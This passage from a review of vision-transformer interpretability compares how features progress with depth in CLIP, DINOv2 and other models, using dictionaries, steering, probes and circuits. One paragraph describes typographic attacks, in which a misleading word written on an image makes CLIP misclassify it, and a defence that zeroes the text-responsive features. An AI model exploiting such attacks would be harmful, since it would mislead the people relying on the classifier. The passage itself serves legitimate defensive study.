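The masked autoencoder fits the argument well. It is trained to reconstruct pixels, and its neurons keep responding to surface properties into deeper layers than those of other models. Some neurons in its last layer still respond most strongly to plain textures. As in the other models, colours become less common and objects more common in later layers, but the shift is smaller.

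For CLIP, Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that captions often describe what people are doing. ImageNet's class names are nearly all names of things, so a supervised ViT has less reason to group pictures by activity. A quarter of the labelled neurons is about 77 per layer, too many to blame on a few bad labels. It is less clear what these neurons detect, because the activity words include "golf", "fishing" and "cooking", and a neuron that responds to greens and golf clubs would be labelled "golf" whether or not anyone in the picture is playing. Some of CLIP's late-layer neurons may therefore be object detectors labelled with the names of activities. *VisualScratchpad* offers some independent support for activity features, as it found features for scenes and events in the deepest layers of a larger CLIP model.

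DINOv2's share of object neurons rises steeply in the last layer, where the other networks change more gradually. This rise is harder to explain, because DINOv2 is trained without object labels or captions.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the training objective, because the networks also learned from different images. The supervised ViT was trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images, and CLIP on image-caption pairs from the web. If CLIP's training data contains more photographs of people playing sport than the other datasets, the images alone might explain its activity neurons.

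### Training an existing network on a new task

Dorszewski and colleagues also trained the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP further on two narrow tasks, telling 200 bird species apart and sorting microscope images of blood cells into eight types. Each network can then be compared with itself before and after the extra training.

After training on blood cells, the number of different labels fell, mainly in the late layers. Colours and textures took up a larger share, and objects, activities and natural elements a smaller one. The usual final step, from textures to objects, therefore weakened when the task no longer involved objects. The task and the pictures changed together, so the experiment shows only that deep layers adapt to both changes combined.

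Training on birds had less uniform effects. CLIP's late layers gained many neurons for natural elements and organisms, whereas DINOv2 and the supervised ViT hardly changed. DINOv2 and CLIP used the same learning rate, so a smaller step size doesn't explain DINOv2's stability. More likely, DINOv2 and the supervised ViT changed little because they already had a very high share of such neurons. They also classified the birds better, with accuracies of 87 and 84 per cent against CLIP's 80. Apparently, less of CLIP's late-layer capacity had been used for animals, and more for other things that captions mention.

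### Captions or data?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed the difference in training data by training CLIP and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) from scratch on the same 10 million images. Both models were ViT-B/16s trained for 20 epochs, but only CLIP was trained with the captions. A linear classifier on top of each model reached nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 65.8 per cent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO.

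The two still differed on finer distinctions. CLIP reached 74.7 per cent on car models, compared with 54.1 for DINO, and 52.3 per cent on bird species, compared with 43.0. DINO was slightly ahead on flowers, so captions do not help with every fine-grained task. Captions may help most where they tend to name the exact type, as they plausibly do for cars.

Liu and colleagues next searched for pairs of images whose embeddings were very similar in one model (a cosine above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). The pairs that matched only in CLIP showed the same kind of object or the same written text in different styles, while those that matched only in DINO shared colours or a visual style. This would be expected if captions push a network to ignore appearance, since captions for a photograph and a drawing of a dog both contain the word "dog".

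Two small tests measured the contrast. On images of single letters and digits, the average cosine similarity between different characters was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separates them better. On simple patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.478 for DINO and 0.497 for CLIP. The second gap is tiny, and cosines from two different spaces are hard to compare without a common baseline. The evidence that CLIP is more sensitive to writing is much stronger than the evidence that DINO is more sensitive to patterns.

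The experiment is the best evidence that captions themselves change what a ViT represents. But it covered only the final output of each model, so the difference could build up gradually from the middle layers or appear in the last one or two.

### Brazil, accidents and the word "milk"

Dictionaries show in more detail what captions add. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet images to train one dictionary on layer 11 of CLIP and another on layer 11 of DINOv2, each with 24,576 features.

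One CLIP feature fired on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the wave-patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature in DINOv2's dictionary also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Another CLIP feature, for accidents, fired on crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 feature was again unreliable, and its top images had nothing to do with crashes.

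A flag, a pavement and a bay look quite different, but people write "Brazil" next to all three. There is no obvious reason for a network trained without text to give them a common direction, so the missing counterpart is plausible. Olson and colleagues did match DINOv2 features to general categories such as whales, but those features group animals that look alike. This suggests that a network can learn general concepts without captions, though it may need captions for concepts whose members look different.

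The evidence from Stevens and colleagues is a few examples they chose by hand, starting with CLIP's features. A single dictionary may also fail to isolate a concept that the network represents, particularly if the concept is rare in the dictionary's training images, as Brazilian landmarks surely are in ImageNet. A comparison at one layer doesn't show how deep in the network "Brazil" first becomes a feature.

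Features that respond to written words show the influence of CLIP's training more clearly. The PatchSAE dictionary, also from layer 11, has several that fire when specific text appears in the image, including the one for "milk" in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*.

Researchers had found such responses in a convolutional version of CLIP before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes single neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. The paper compares them to a type of cell in the human brain, including a neuron that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. The closest match in CLIP was neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer of a large ResNet version. According to the paper, it responds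 to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the text "spider". By comparison, a person detector from InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings of them.

Both of these networks are convolutional, so attention cannot explain the difference between them, and the abstract features in CLIP's deep layers are not peculiar to transformers. CLIP's training could explain the difference, although again the captions came with a far larger and more varied set of images.

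According to the article's credits, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read and proposed a way to exploit it. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on an object or a picture, and CLIP classifies the image by that word. Joseph and colleagues used a dictionary to defend CLIP's ViT-B/32 against these attacks. They added misleading words to images from 100 ImageNet classes and looked for features in the last layer that fired more strongly with the text than without it. They then included other features that point in similar directions, which gave them 495 of 49,152 features, about 1 per cent.

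Setting these features to zero raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 and from 54 to 79. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by only 0.7 points. So CLIP relies on these features when text misleads it, but hardly needs them for ordinary photographs. The experiment covered only the last layer, so it doesn't show where in the network CLIP starts to process text. Ghiasi and colleagues found a neuron in layer 5 that responds to "before and after" pictures, which hints that captions may also influence the middle of the network.

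### Steering CLIP at different depths

One way to find out what a feature contributes is to force it to a high value and watch CLIP's output. Joseph and colleagues did this with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. For each image $i$, CLIP's similarity scores give a probability $P_i(v)$ for every word $v$. The researchers fixed feature $f$ at a chosen strength on all patches and computed the new probabilities $\tilde{P}_i(v)$. Written out over the vocabulary, the steerability of the feature is

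$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

If the original probabilities are spread thinly over many words, a feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1. A feature that spreads it evenly over ten words scores 0.1, because each word contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The researchers called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.1, so in this simple case it has to concentrate the output on fewer than ten words.

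In layer 11, the last layer of this model, 1,322 (11 per cent) of 12,000 sampled features were steerable. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, including one that pushed the entire output to "dragon". Another feature spread its effect over helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15 per cent of features passed the steerability threshold.

Single neurons passed at a similar rate, but there are far fewer of them. A quarter of layer 11's features gave access to about 550 words of the vocabulary, and a quarter of its neurons to about 50. The dictionary gives access to more words because it is 64 times larger than the set of neurons, even though the typical feature adds fewer words than the typical neuron does.

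It would be tempting to read steerability as a measure of abstractness, with the late layers steerable because they hold concepts. But the score depends on other things as well:

- **Distance from the output.** A feature in layer 11 acts almost directly on the vector that CLIP compares with the text. The effect of a feature in layer 2 has to pass through all the later layers, which can change or cancel it.
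- **Vocabulary.** A colour feature in layer 11 could score close to 1 by pushing the output to "green". A feature for vanishing points could score near zero because no common word names what it detects. One of the paper's examples promotes "sand", "desert" and "beach" without settling on any of them, perhaps because its true concept is missing from the list.
- **Unrelated words.** A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two close synonyms.

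A feature's effect on the output can thus vary independently of how abstract its meaning is. Joseph and colleagues illustrate this in their second set of experiments by suppressing features instead.

They used two standard tests in which a classifier tends to rely on an irrelevant cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP has to classify people as male or female, and blond hair is the misleading cue. In Waterbirds, it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is a background of water or land. For each layer $l$, the researchers selected the features that fire more strongly, by at least a margin $\tau$, on images with the cue ($A$) than on those without it ($\bar{A}$):

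$$F^l = \Big\{\, j \;\Big|\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\big[f_j^l(x)\big] > \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \bar{A}}\big[f_j^l(x)\big] + \tau \,\Big\}$$

They set these features to zero and measured accuracy on the group of images that CLIP handles worst. In the strict version, they chose the margin to improve both this score and overall accuracy. In the relaxed version, they prioritized the worst group and allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4 per cent.

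| Test | Worst group, unmodified CLIP | Best layer, strict | Best layer, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (blond hair) | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Suppressing random features changed little. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are best for separating a cue from the rest, but the evidence is stronger for Waterbirds than for CelebA. All the worst-group scores on CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so that group probably contains 180 images. In the strict version, layer 11 reached 80.6 per cent, one image fewer than layers 7 and 8. The table also shows the best of several dictionaries for each layer, which favours lucky results. The difference between the middle and the end of the network is clear on Waterbirds, where the relaxed version gave 34.0 per cent in layer 3 and 33.2 in layer 6, but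 only 23.8 in layer 11.

Hair colour is best suppressed at a later layer than a landscape, the reverse of what a simple reading of the depth progression would predict. The researchers hypothesize that a diffuse property such as a water background becomes mixed with other features as it passes through the network, while a localized one such as hair remains easy to isolate. The cue in Waterbirds may also be less abstract than the word "landscape" implies, since blue colour and a rippled texture identify water well enough. Under either explanation, the best layer for removing a concept is not necessarily the one where it first appears or where CLIP relies on it most. Nobody has run the same tests on DINOv2 or a supervised ViT, so the pattern is not evidence for or against an effect of captions.

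### Similar counts across three objectives

The main counter-evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, where feature categories change with depth in much the same way in the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. If captions reshaped the deep layers, one might expect CLIP's feature categories to change differently from those of the other two models.

The same paper has a second result of this kind. For each image, the Yonsei group identified the 100 features in every layer that contribute most to the score of the correct class. It then measured how far the sets $A$ and $B$ from two images overlap:

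$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Two images that share 40 of their 100 features have a score of 0.4, from which the group subtracted the overlap expected by chance. In all three networks, images of the same class overlapped more in the later layers, while the overlap between images of different classes stayed low. This suggests that all three objectives lead to shared features for things of the same kind. But the selection favours this result, because features chosen for their effect on the class "hen" are likely to include hen features near the output of any network that can recognise hens.

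Neither result rules out a difference in content, because the categories are too broad to show one. CLIP's accident feature and the supervised ViT's feature for animal foreheads would both count as "semantic". If CLIP replaced half of its semantic features with activities and countries, its profile would not change. *From Colors to Classes* found CLIP's surplus of activity neurons because it counted activities separately.

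Its finer categories still miss the features for written words. CLIP-Dissect would probably label a neuron that responds to the written word "milk" as "milk", and the count would include it among the ordinary nouns. The Yonsei group has no category for text either. Neither depth profile therefore shows these features, which are the most distinctive product of CLIP's training.

The Yonsei group's choice of networks and layers also matters. A supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP all have to recognise what a picture shows, whatever the framing, lighting or wording. The group did not include a masked autoencoder, which does not have to do this and differs most from the others in its middle layers. The group's annotated features also appear to stop before the output of the last layer, where DINOv2's object neurons increase most.

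The group said it would release its annotations. Sorting the existing "semantic" and "object" features into finer categories would be enough to test directly whether activities are as common among CLIP's late features as among its late neurons. If they are, about 50 of the 200 annotated features in each late layer of CLIP should concern activities, and far fewer should in the supervised ViT.

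## The case that the order partly reflects how features are found and labelled

Researchers extract features with a dictionary and then name them, and either step could make a network look more orderly than it is. But a bias can explain the depth progression only if it acts differently at different depths. For example, a preference for object words that affected every layer equally would raise the share of features labelled as objects in every layer without removing the trend.

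### Whole images, patches and averages

Showing only whole images when displaying features creates a bias that varies with depth, because it makes early layers seem to have fewer interpretable features than they do. Correcting this bias does not remove the order. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used patch displays in its census and still found colours and lines in early layers and objects in late ones.

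A feature's label also depends on which images the rater sees. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) rank images by a feature's average activation over all patches. Suppose a feature detects vertical lines in a ViT-B/32, which divides each image into 49 patches. If it fires at strength 10 on one patch of a flagpole photograph and nowhere else, its average is about 0.2. If it fires at strength 2 on every patch of a curtain photograph, its average is 2. The curtain ranks higher, so a rater may call the feature "folded fabric". One of the paper's layer 4 features has theatre curtains and mosquito nets as its top images, and the researchers suspect that it responds to repeated lines.

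Ranking by the single strongest patch would have put the flagpole first. Whether a feature is labelled "line" or "texture" in a depth profile therefore depends partly on the ranking rule, but no ranking rule is likely to cause a line detector to be labelled a dog detector.

### Object words and object photographs

Automatic labelling usually relies on a fixed list of words, as in the CLIP-Dissect comparison of four ViTs. The Yonsei group objects that such methods miss subtle concepts that CLIP represents poorly. For example, a list of common nouns includes "dog" but has no entry for the gap between two objects. Captioning models have a similar bias because most learn from descriptions of whole images, which focus on objects.

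Suresh and colleagues' measure of interpretability shows how this can affect layers unequally. They take the 16 images that activate a feature most, encode their ImageNet class names with CLIP's text encoder, and call the feature interpretable if the average cosine similarity between the embeddings is above 0.75. An elephant feature passes, but one that reliably detects blue fails because its images might show a jay, a swimming pool and a police van. They acknowledge that they undercount concepts outside ImageNet's labels, and early layers probably contain more of these.

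Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tried to name features using hand-drawn object outlines in COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. A feature took the name of an object category if at least half of its activation fell inside that category's outlines. In DINOv2, 3 of 640 sampled features qualified in layer 6, and 65 did in layer 11, where the dictionary was half the size. The increase fits the depth progression, although the smaller dictionary may have contributed to it. But about nine in ten of the layer 11 features still had no name, perhaps because they respond to parts, materials or textures, which the annotations do not outline.

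The photographs also influence what a dictionary contains. ImageNet pictures usually centre on one object, and the object varies from picture to picture, so object features are useful for reconstructing them. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the last layer of DINOv2 using photographs of birds. For a user study, they picked two of the most active features, which responded to leafless branches and to water. Choosing the most active features favours those that cover large areas, but the example shows that a late layer can look much less object-centred on other pictures.

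A census that uses ImageNet at every layer can still show a real change with depth, because the network's representation of the same images changes.

### Dictionary settings

Dictionaries for different layers can also differ in size and sparsity, as the Yonsei group's do. Suresh and colleagues used 49,152 features in each of their ordinary ImageNet dictionaries on CLIP, but the weight of the sparsity penalty ranged from 0.4 in layer 3 to 0.0000000004 in layer 11. The share of live features varied between 45 and 100 per cent.

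Using the same settings everywhere does not solve the problem. Li trained all dictionaries with one recipe and one penalty, yet in dictionaries of 6,144 features, a token activated an average of 552 features in layer 6 of DINOv2 and 223 in layer 11 of SigLIP, an image and text model similar to CLIP. Researchers usually cannot hold both the settings and the reconstruction quality constant.

Dictionary size could distort a count of feature types, because a larger dictionary tends to split a general feature into specific ones. "Dog", for example, may become a dozen breeds. If colours split less than objects do, a larger dictionary will contain a higher share of object features even when the layer's content is the same. Deeper layers mostly needed larger dictionaries or more active features in the Yonsei study, so some of the rise in object features could come from splitting. The group trained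 dictionaries of many sizes at each layer, and labelling a sample of features from several of them would show how much each type's share depends on size.

### Interpretability scores that disagree

An automatic score of how interpretable features are would make it easier to compare layers without relying on a few raters. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted one from research on language models, the autointerpretability score. It tests whether a description of a feature predicts where the feature fires:

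1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a vision-language model caption every cell, describing only texture, shapes and colours.
2. Give a language model the captions for five images that strongly activate the feature, along with the activation in each cell, and ask for the common concept.
3. Give the language model that concept and the captions for ten new images, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
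4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The study tested 27 combinations of three vision models, three types of dictionary and three sets of photographs, with up to 200 features in each. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the captions reduced it to about zero, so the captions carry relevant information. In the user study, 16 people did the same task for the branch and water features, and their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. That correlation is based on only 14 images and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

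The researchers compared this score with six common measures of dictionary quality. Only three pairs among the seven measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from the one expected. In particular, the autointerpretability score did not agree with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's images are:

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq l} a_i\, a_l\, S_{il}$$

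Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $k$ on image $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$ according to a different vision model. Because the sum is divided by the number of all image pairs, rare features score low even if their images are almost identical. With 1,000 images, a feature that fires at full strength on ten matching images and nowhere else scores 90/999,000, or 0.00009. The disagreement between the two scores may therefore partly reflect how often features fire.

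Chiaburu and colleagues also compared four layers of DINOv2 on the bird photographs.

| Layer | Monosemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| Final | 0.050 | 0.35 |

Layer 2 is the most interpretable by the first measure and layer 5 by the second. The paper concludes that earlier layers are more interpretable than the final one, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence for this. Replacing the bird photographs with a general collection of objects lowered the final layer's autointerpretability score from 0.35 to 0.20, a bigger change than any difference between layers. Each cell of the caption grid also covers 12 to 16 patches of a typical ViT, so averaging within a cell hides features that fire on one patch, as whole-image displays do.

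The dictionaries used for the layer comparison are unusually dense, with about half of the 12,288 features firing on each patch, so the low scores may not generalise to sparser dictionaries. The study is still a good reason not to rank layers by a single score. It does not test the order of feature types, because a layer of clear colour features and a layer of clear dog features could have the same score.

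### Another seed, another dictionary

Dictionary training starts from random numbers, so a different seed gives a different dictionary. Li tested whether the seed affects what features do. For each of several settings, he trained five dictionaries that differed only in their seed and sampled 128 features from each. He then matched each sampled feature to one in each of the other four dictionaries by the direction of their vectors, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

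He then removed a feature's contribution from every token, let the rest of the network run, and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. He did the same for the matching feature, whose removal caused a change $\delta'$, and computed the error over 500 images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which is the error when the second change points in the same direction as the first but is half as large.

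| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

The second setting was used to develop the test, and Li reports its results separately from those of the three main settings. When he shuffled the matches among the trained features, no pair passed in any of the main settings, so the successes are not due to chance.

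Most of the failures come from the dictionaries, not from later layers magnifying small differences. A similar error can be computed at the edited layer itself, without running the rest of the network:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two features' directions, $\rho$ measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong features with $c$ = 0.96 and $\rho$ = 0.9 have an error of 0.27 and fail, although they point in almost the same direction. At layer 6, this simpler calculation correctly predicted the outcome for all but 34 of the 2,560 pairs.

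Moving from layer 6 to layer 11 raised the share of passing pairs by 29 points, and halving the dictionary at layer 11 raised it by another 29. Researchers who change both the layer and the dictionary size therefore cannot attribute a difference in reliability to depth alone. The low share at layer 6 also makes single examples from the middle layers, such as the Yonsei group's detector for animal foreheads, less convincing, because another seed might not produce a feature with the same effect.

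The share of each feature type could still be stable, since two dictionaries might contain different dog features but equally many of them. Li's object names give some support for this. When both features in a pair had a name, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. These are unusually clear object features, so the result may not hold for the rest of the dictionary. Labelling a sample of features from several seeds at each layer would give error bars for a depth profile.

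### Dictionaries trained on noise

Suresh and colleagues went further and trained dictionaries without photographs. They generated 1.3 million images of random pixels, ran them through a CLIP ViT-B/32, and trained one dictionary per layer on the resulting vectors. After training, they used 50,000 ImageNet photographs to find out what activated each feature.

| Layer | Examples of features from the noise dictionaries |
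|---|---|
| 3 | a fixed position in the image; repetitive texture; water behind birds |
| 4 | folded fabric; mesh; grass |
| 5 | clouds and water; soft, lumpy food; printed text |
| 6 | furry dogs; cheeseburgers; watermarks |
| 8 | fingers holding something; dog ears; odometers |
| 10 | birds of prey; mountain landscapes; daisy-like flowers |
| 12 | jack-o'-lanterns; elephants; cat faces |

The examples run from positions and textures to objects, much as in ordinary dictionaries. There are only three examples per layer, and no count by type.

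A supporter of the depth progression can argue that the order must come from the network, because random pixels contain no objects such as elephants. CLIP's trained weights turn any input into combinations of the directions the model uses, so a dictionary can recover those directions even from noise. This also answers part of the objection about ImageNet, since its object-centred photographs did not influence which features the dictionaries learned.

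A sceptic can reply that the labels may only describe how each layer arranges photographs, since they come from each feature's top images. In layer 3, CLIP places pictures with similar textures close together, so an arbitrary direction might pick out a texture. By layer 12, it places pictures of elephants close together, so many arbitrary directions might have several elephants among their top images. Finding an "elephant feature" would then not show that the network uses that direction as a unit.

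Both interpretations are compatible with a real change in the network from texture to category. They differ on whether dictionary features are good evidence for how the network represents that change. Scoring random directions the same way at each layer would help to decide between them. Olson and colleagues compared dictionary features with random directions in DINOv2, and their results favour the dictionaries, though they trained their dictionaries on photographs and used a strict criterion.

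Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the features affect CLIP's output. They added a feature's direction to the vectors of 32 unrelated photographs and called the feature steerable if CLIP changed its label for all 32 to the feature's label. A small share of features passed, particularly in the early and middle layers. For those features, at least, the label describes both the photographs that activate the feature and the direction's effect on CLIP's output.

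Retraining the noise dictionaries from different seeds gave an overlap of 35 per cent in the first three layers, 14 per cent in layers 5 and 6, and 25 per cent in deeper layers. This variation arises in dictionary training, because the network is fixed and gives the same output each time, though Suresh and colleagues describe the middle layers as exploring a wider range of concepts. The dip may mean the middle layers are harder to break down into features. It could also come from the training settings, since the learning rate differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers. Li's low figure for layer 6 of DINOv2 makes the first explanation more plausible.

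A more direct control would be to train a dictionary at each layer of a ViT with random weights and label the features by the usual procedure. Such a network has learned nothing about objects, so if its features also seemed to progress from textures to objects, the method would be at fault. If they remained colours, positions and simple patterns at every layer, the progression in trained networks would have to come from training. Two studies from 2026 use untrained networks as a control, but for neurons and simple classifiers rather than dictionaries.

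### Measuring orientation with gratings

The first of these studies avoids naming features by choosing the images in advance. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed ViTs gratings, which are striped patterns with a known angle. They used 36 angles, five stripe widths and four stripe positions. Neuroscientists use the same patterns to find cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at one angle.

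The researchers trained a dictionary of 2,048 features at each of nine depths, with identical settings throughout. The training images were 256 photographs, which they rotated at random because ordinary photographs contain more horizontal and vertical lines than diagonal ones. They then measured each feature's response $r(\theta)$ to every angle, subtracted its smallest response, and computed an orientation selectivity index:

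$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k r(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r(\theta_k)}$$

The factor of 2 is needed because a grating looks the same after half a turn. A feature that fires at only one angle scores 1. One that fires equally at 0 and 90 degrees scores 0, because the two terms cancel, and one that fires equally at 0 and 45 degrees scores 0.71. To test whether a score was higher than chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the angles and recomputed the score. They counted a feature as selective if fewer than about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores were as high as the real one.

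Across models with five training objectives, the early layers had the most selective features. The decline came earliest in AIMv2, which learns by predicting image patches and text in sequence. Of these models, the masked autoencoder kept the most selective features in its deep layers. The result agrees with the census on the early part of the progression, and it did not require a person or language model to name the features. The dictionaries remain a weakness because dead features do not respond to gratings, so a layer with more of them would appear less selective.

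For a second measure, which needs no dictionary, Mohan and colleagues tested whether gratings with similar angles produce similar vectors at a given layer, and gratings with different angles produce different ones. In most models, this correspondence rose with depth and then fell. It peaked about a quarter of the way through DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and about a tenth of the way through AIMv2. In the masked autoencoder, it was still rising at the last layer.

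Yet the deep layers still encode orientation. A linear readout explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in orientation at every layer of every model. The fall in the other measures means that orientation no longer dominates the differences between vectors, which fits a shift in the proportions of early and later features better than a replacement of one by the other.

For the untrained control, the researchers followed the feed-forward neurons of a large CLIP model through training. The network already had some orientation-selective neurons when its weights were random, so their presence alone is not evidence of learning. Training increased their number in the early and middle layers and reduced selectivity in the deep ones, so the difference between early and late layers is at least partly learned. Making the same comparison for dictionary features would test the main evidence more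 directly.

### Boundaries and distance

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) trained linear probes, simple models that predict a known property from a network's vectors. It tested a supervised ViT-B/16 at 13 points, from the patch embeddings (layer 0) to the output of layer 12. At each point, one probe predicted whether a patch contains part of a boundary that people had marked in a photograph. Another predicted the average distance from the camera to whatever the patch shows, in indoor scenes. The paper repeated both tests on a ViT with random weights.

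The boundary score in the table is average precision. A perfect ranking of patches scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.34, because that is the share of test patches that contain a boundary. The distance error is in metres, and lower is better.

| Layer | Boundary score, trained | Boundary score, untrained | Distance error, trained | Distance error, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
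| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 1.08 | – |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

Sanghavi mainly concludes that probes do best on boundaries at layer 5 and on distance at layer 8, so local structure comes before the layout of the whole scene. The boundary peak is clear enough, although layer 6 is practically equal. The distance peak is unclear because the errors at layers 5 and 8 are the same to three decimal places in the paper's units. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer did best on boundaries at layers 6 and 7 and on distance at layer 6, which removes the gap between the two peaks.

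The improvement leading up to each peak is better evidence for an order. By layer 3, the boundary score had completed 96 per cent of its total rise, but the distance error had completed only 20 per cent of its fall. By layer 4, the distance error had completed 95 per cent. Boundaries seem to become readable about one layer before distances, rather than three.

The untrained network's boundary score also rose after layer 0, to about 0.60, so part of the early improvement requires no training. By layer 12, the trained network scored barely better than the untrained one. Position embeddings probably help with distance, since the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something closer than the top. A probe also shows only that information is present. When Sanghavi removed the direction that the distance probe reads, the probe's error rose by 49 to 165 per cent, but he acknowledges that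 this does not show that the network uses distance to classify images.

A boundary peak at layer 5 of 12 is compatible with "edges first", because boundaries are not the same as edges. The people who marked the photographs drew the outlines of objects and regions, not every change in brightness. A patch of gravel is full of edges but may contain no boundary, and a network has to compare the patch with its surroundings to tell the difference.

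The low score at layer 0 also has a mathematical cause. A patch embedding is a weighted sum of pixels, so a linear probe's output is too. If such a sum goes up for an edge from dark to light, it goes down by the same amount for the reverse edge. The probe therefore cannot detect both, even if the embedding contains good edge filters. In InceptionV1, the complex Gabors in the second layer overcome the same limitation.

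"Edges first" is thus accurate for small, oriented edges, which the first few layers of most ViTs represent prominently, but object boundaries become easiest to read nearer the middle of the network. InceptionV1's boundary detectors are similarly delayed, appearing only in mixed3b.

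## Whether later features are built from earlier ones

In InceptionV1, line detectors feed curve detectors, and detectors for windows and wheels feed a car detector. Olah and colleagues read these connections from the network's weights. A list of feature types ordered by depth doesn't include such connections, so it can't show whether later features are built from earlier ones. A ViT might represent green in layer 2 and apples in layer 9 without using the green feature to recognise apples, because the residual stream carries the original patch embedding forward and later layers can read it directly.

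If ViTs build curves from lines and objects from parts, they resemble convolutional networks in how they form features as well as in the order in which feature types appear. Otherwise, they reach the same order in a different way, which would be expected if transformers organise depth in their own way. Causal links between features would also weaken the objection that the order comes from labelling, because such links don't depend on how the features are labelled.

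A later feature can depend on an earlier one without being built from it. For example, the residual stream may carry a feature for the color green from layer 4 to layer 5, where a separate dictionary also recovers it. This persistence differs from composition, which requires several earlier features to combine into a new one, but many measures of dependence do not distinguish the two.

### The residual replacement model

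*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* connects the dictionaries from its census into a graph. Each feature is a node. Each layer also has an error node, which stands for whatever its dictionary failed to reconstruct. Edges run from one layer to the next, and for a given image the importance of the edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

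$m$ is the network's raw score for the image's class minus the average over all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. Suppose a green feature has an activation of 5 and a median of 1. If each extra unit of green raises an apple feature by 0.3, and each extra unit of apple raises $m$ by 2, the edge from green to apple has an importance of 2 × 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 2.4. This estimates how much $m$ would fall, through the apple feature alone, if the green feature dropped to its median.

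The circuit for an image then grows backwards from the output:

1. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features that matter most to the class score.
2. In the layer before, keep the $k$ features whose edges to the features already chosen have the highest total importance.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Earlier methods for language models ranked features by their effect on everything downstream. This method counts only the effect a feature has through features already in the circuit, which makes the circuit easier to read as a causal chain.

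A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so an edge between two features could represent 197² = 38,809 separate links between tokens. The Yonsei group averages each feature over all tokens, which makes the computation about 200 times faster and the graph small enough for a person to read.

### The Granny Smith circuit

The group's main example is a circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, with three features per layer. In layers 0 to 5, these are mainly features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that fires only on Granny Smiths appears in layer 9, continues to the last layer and dominates the classification.

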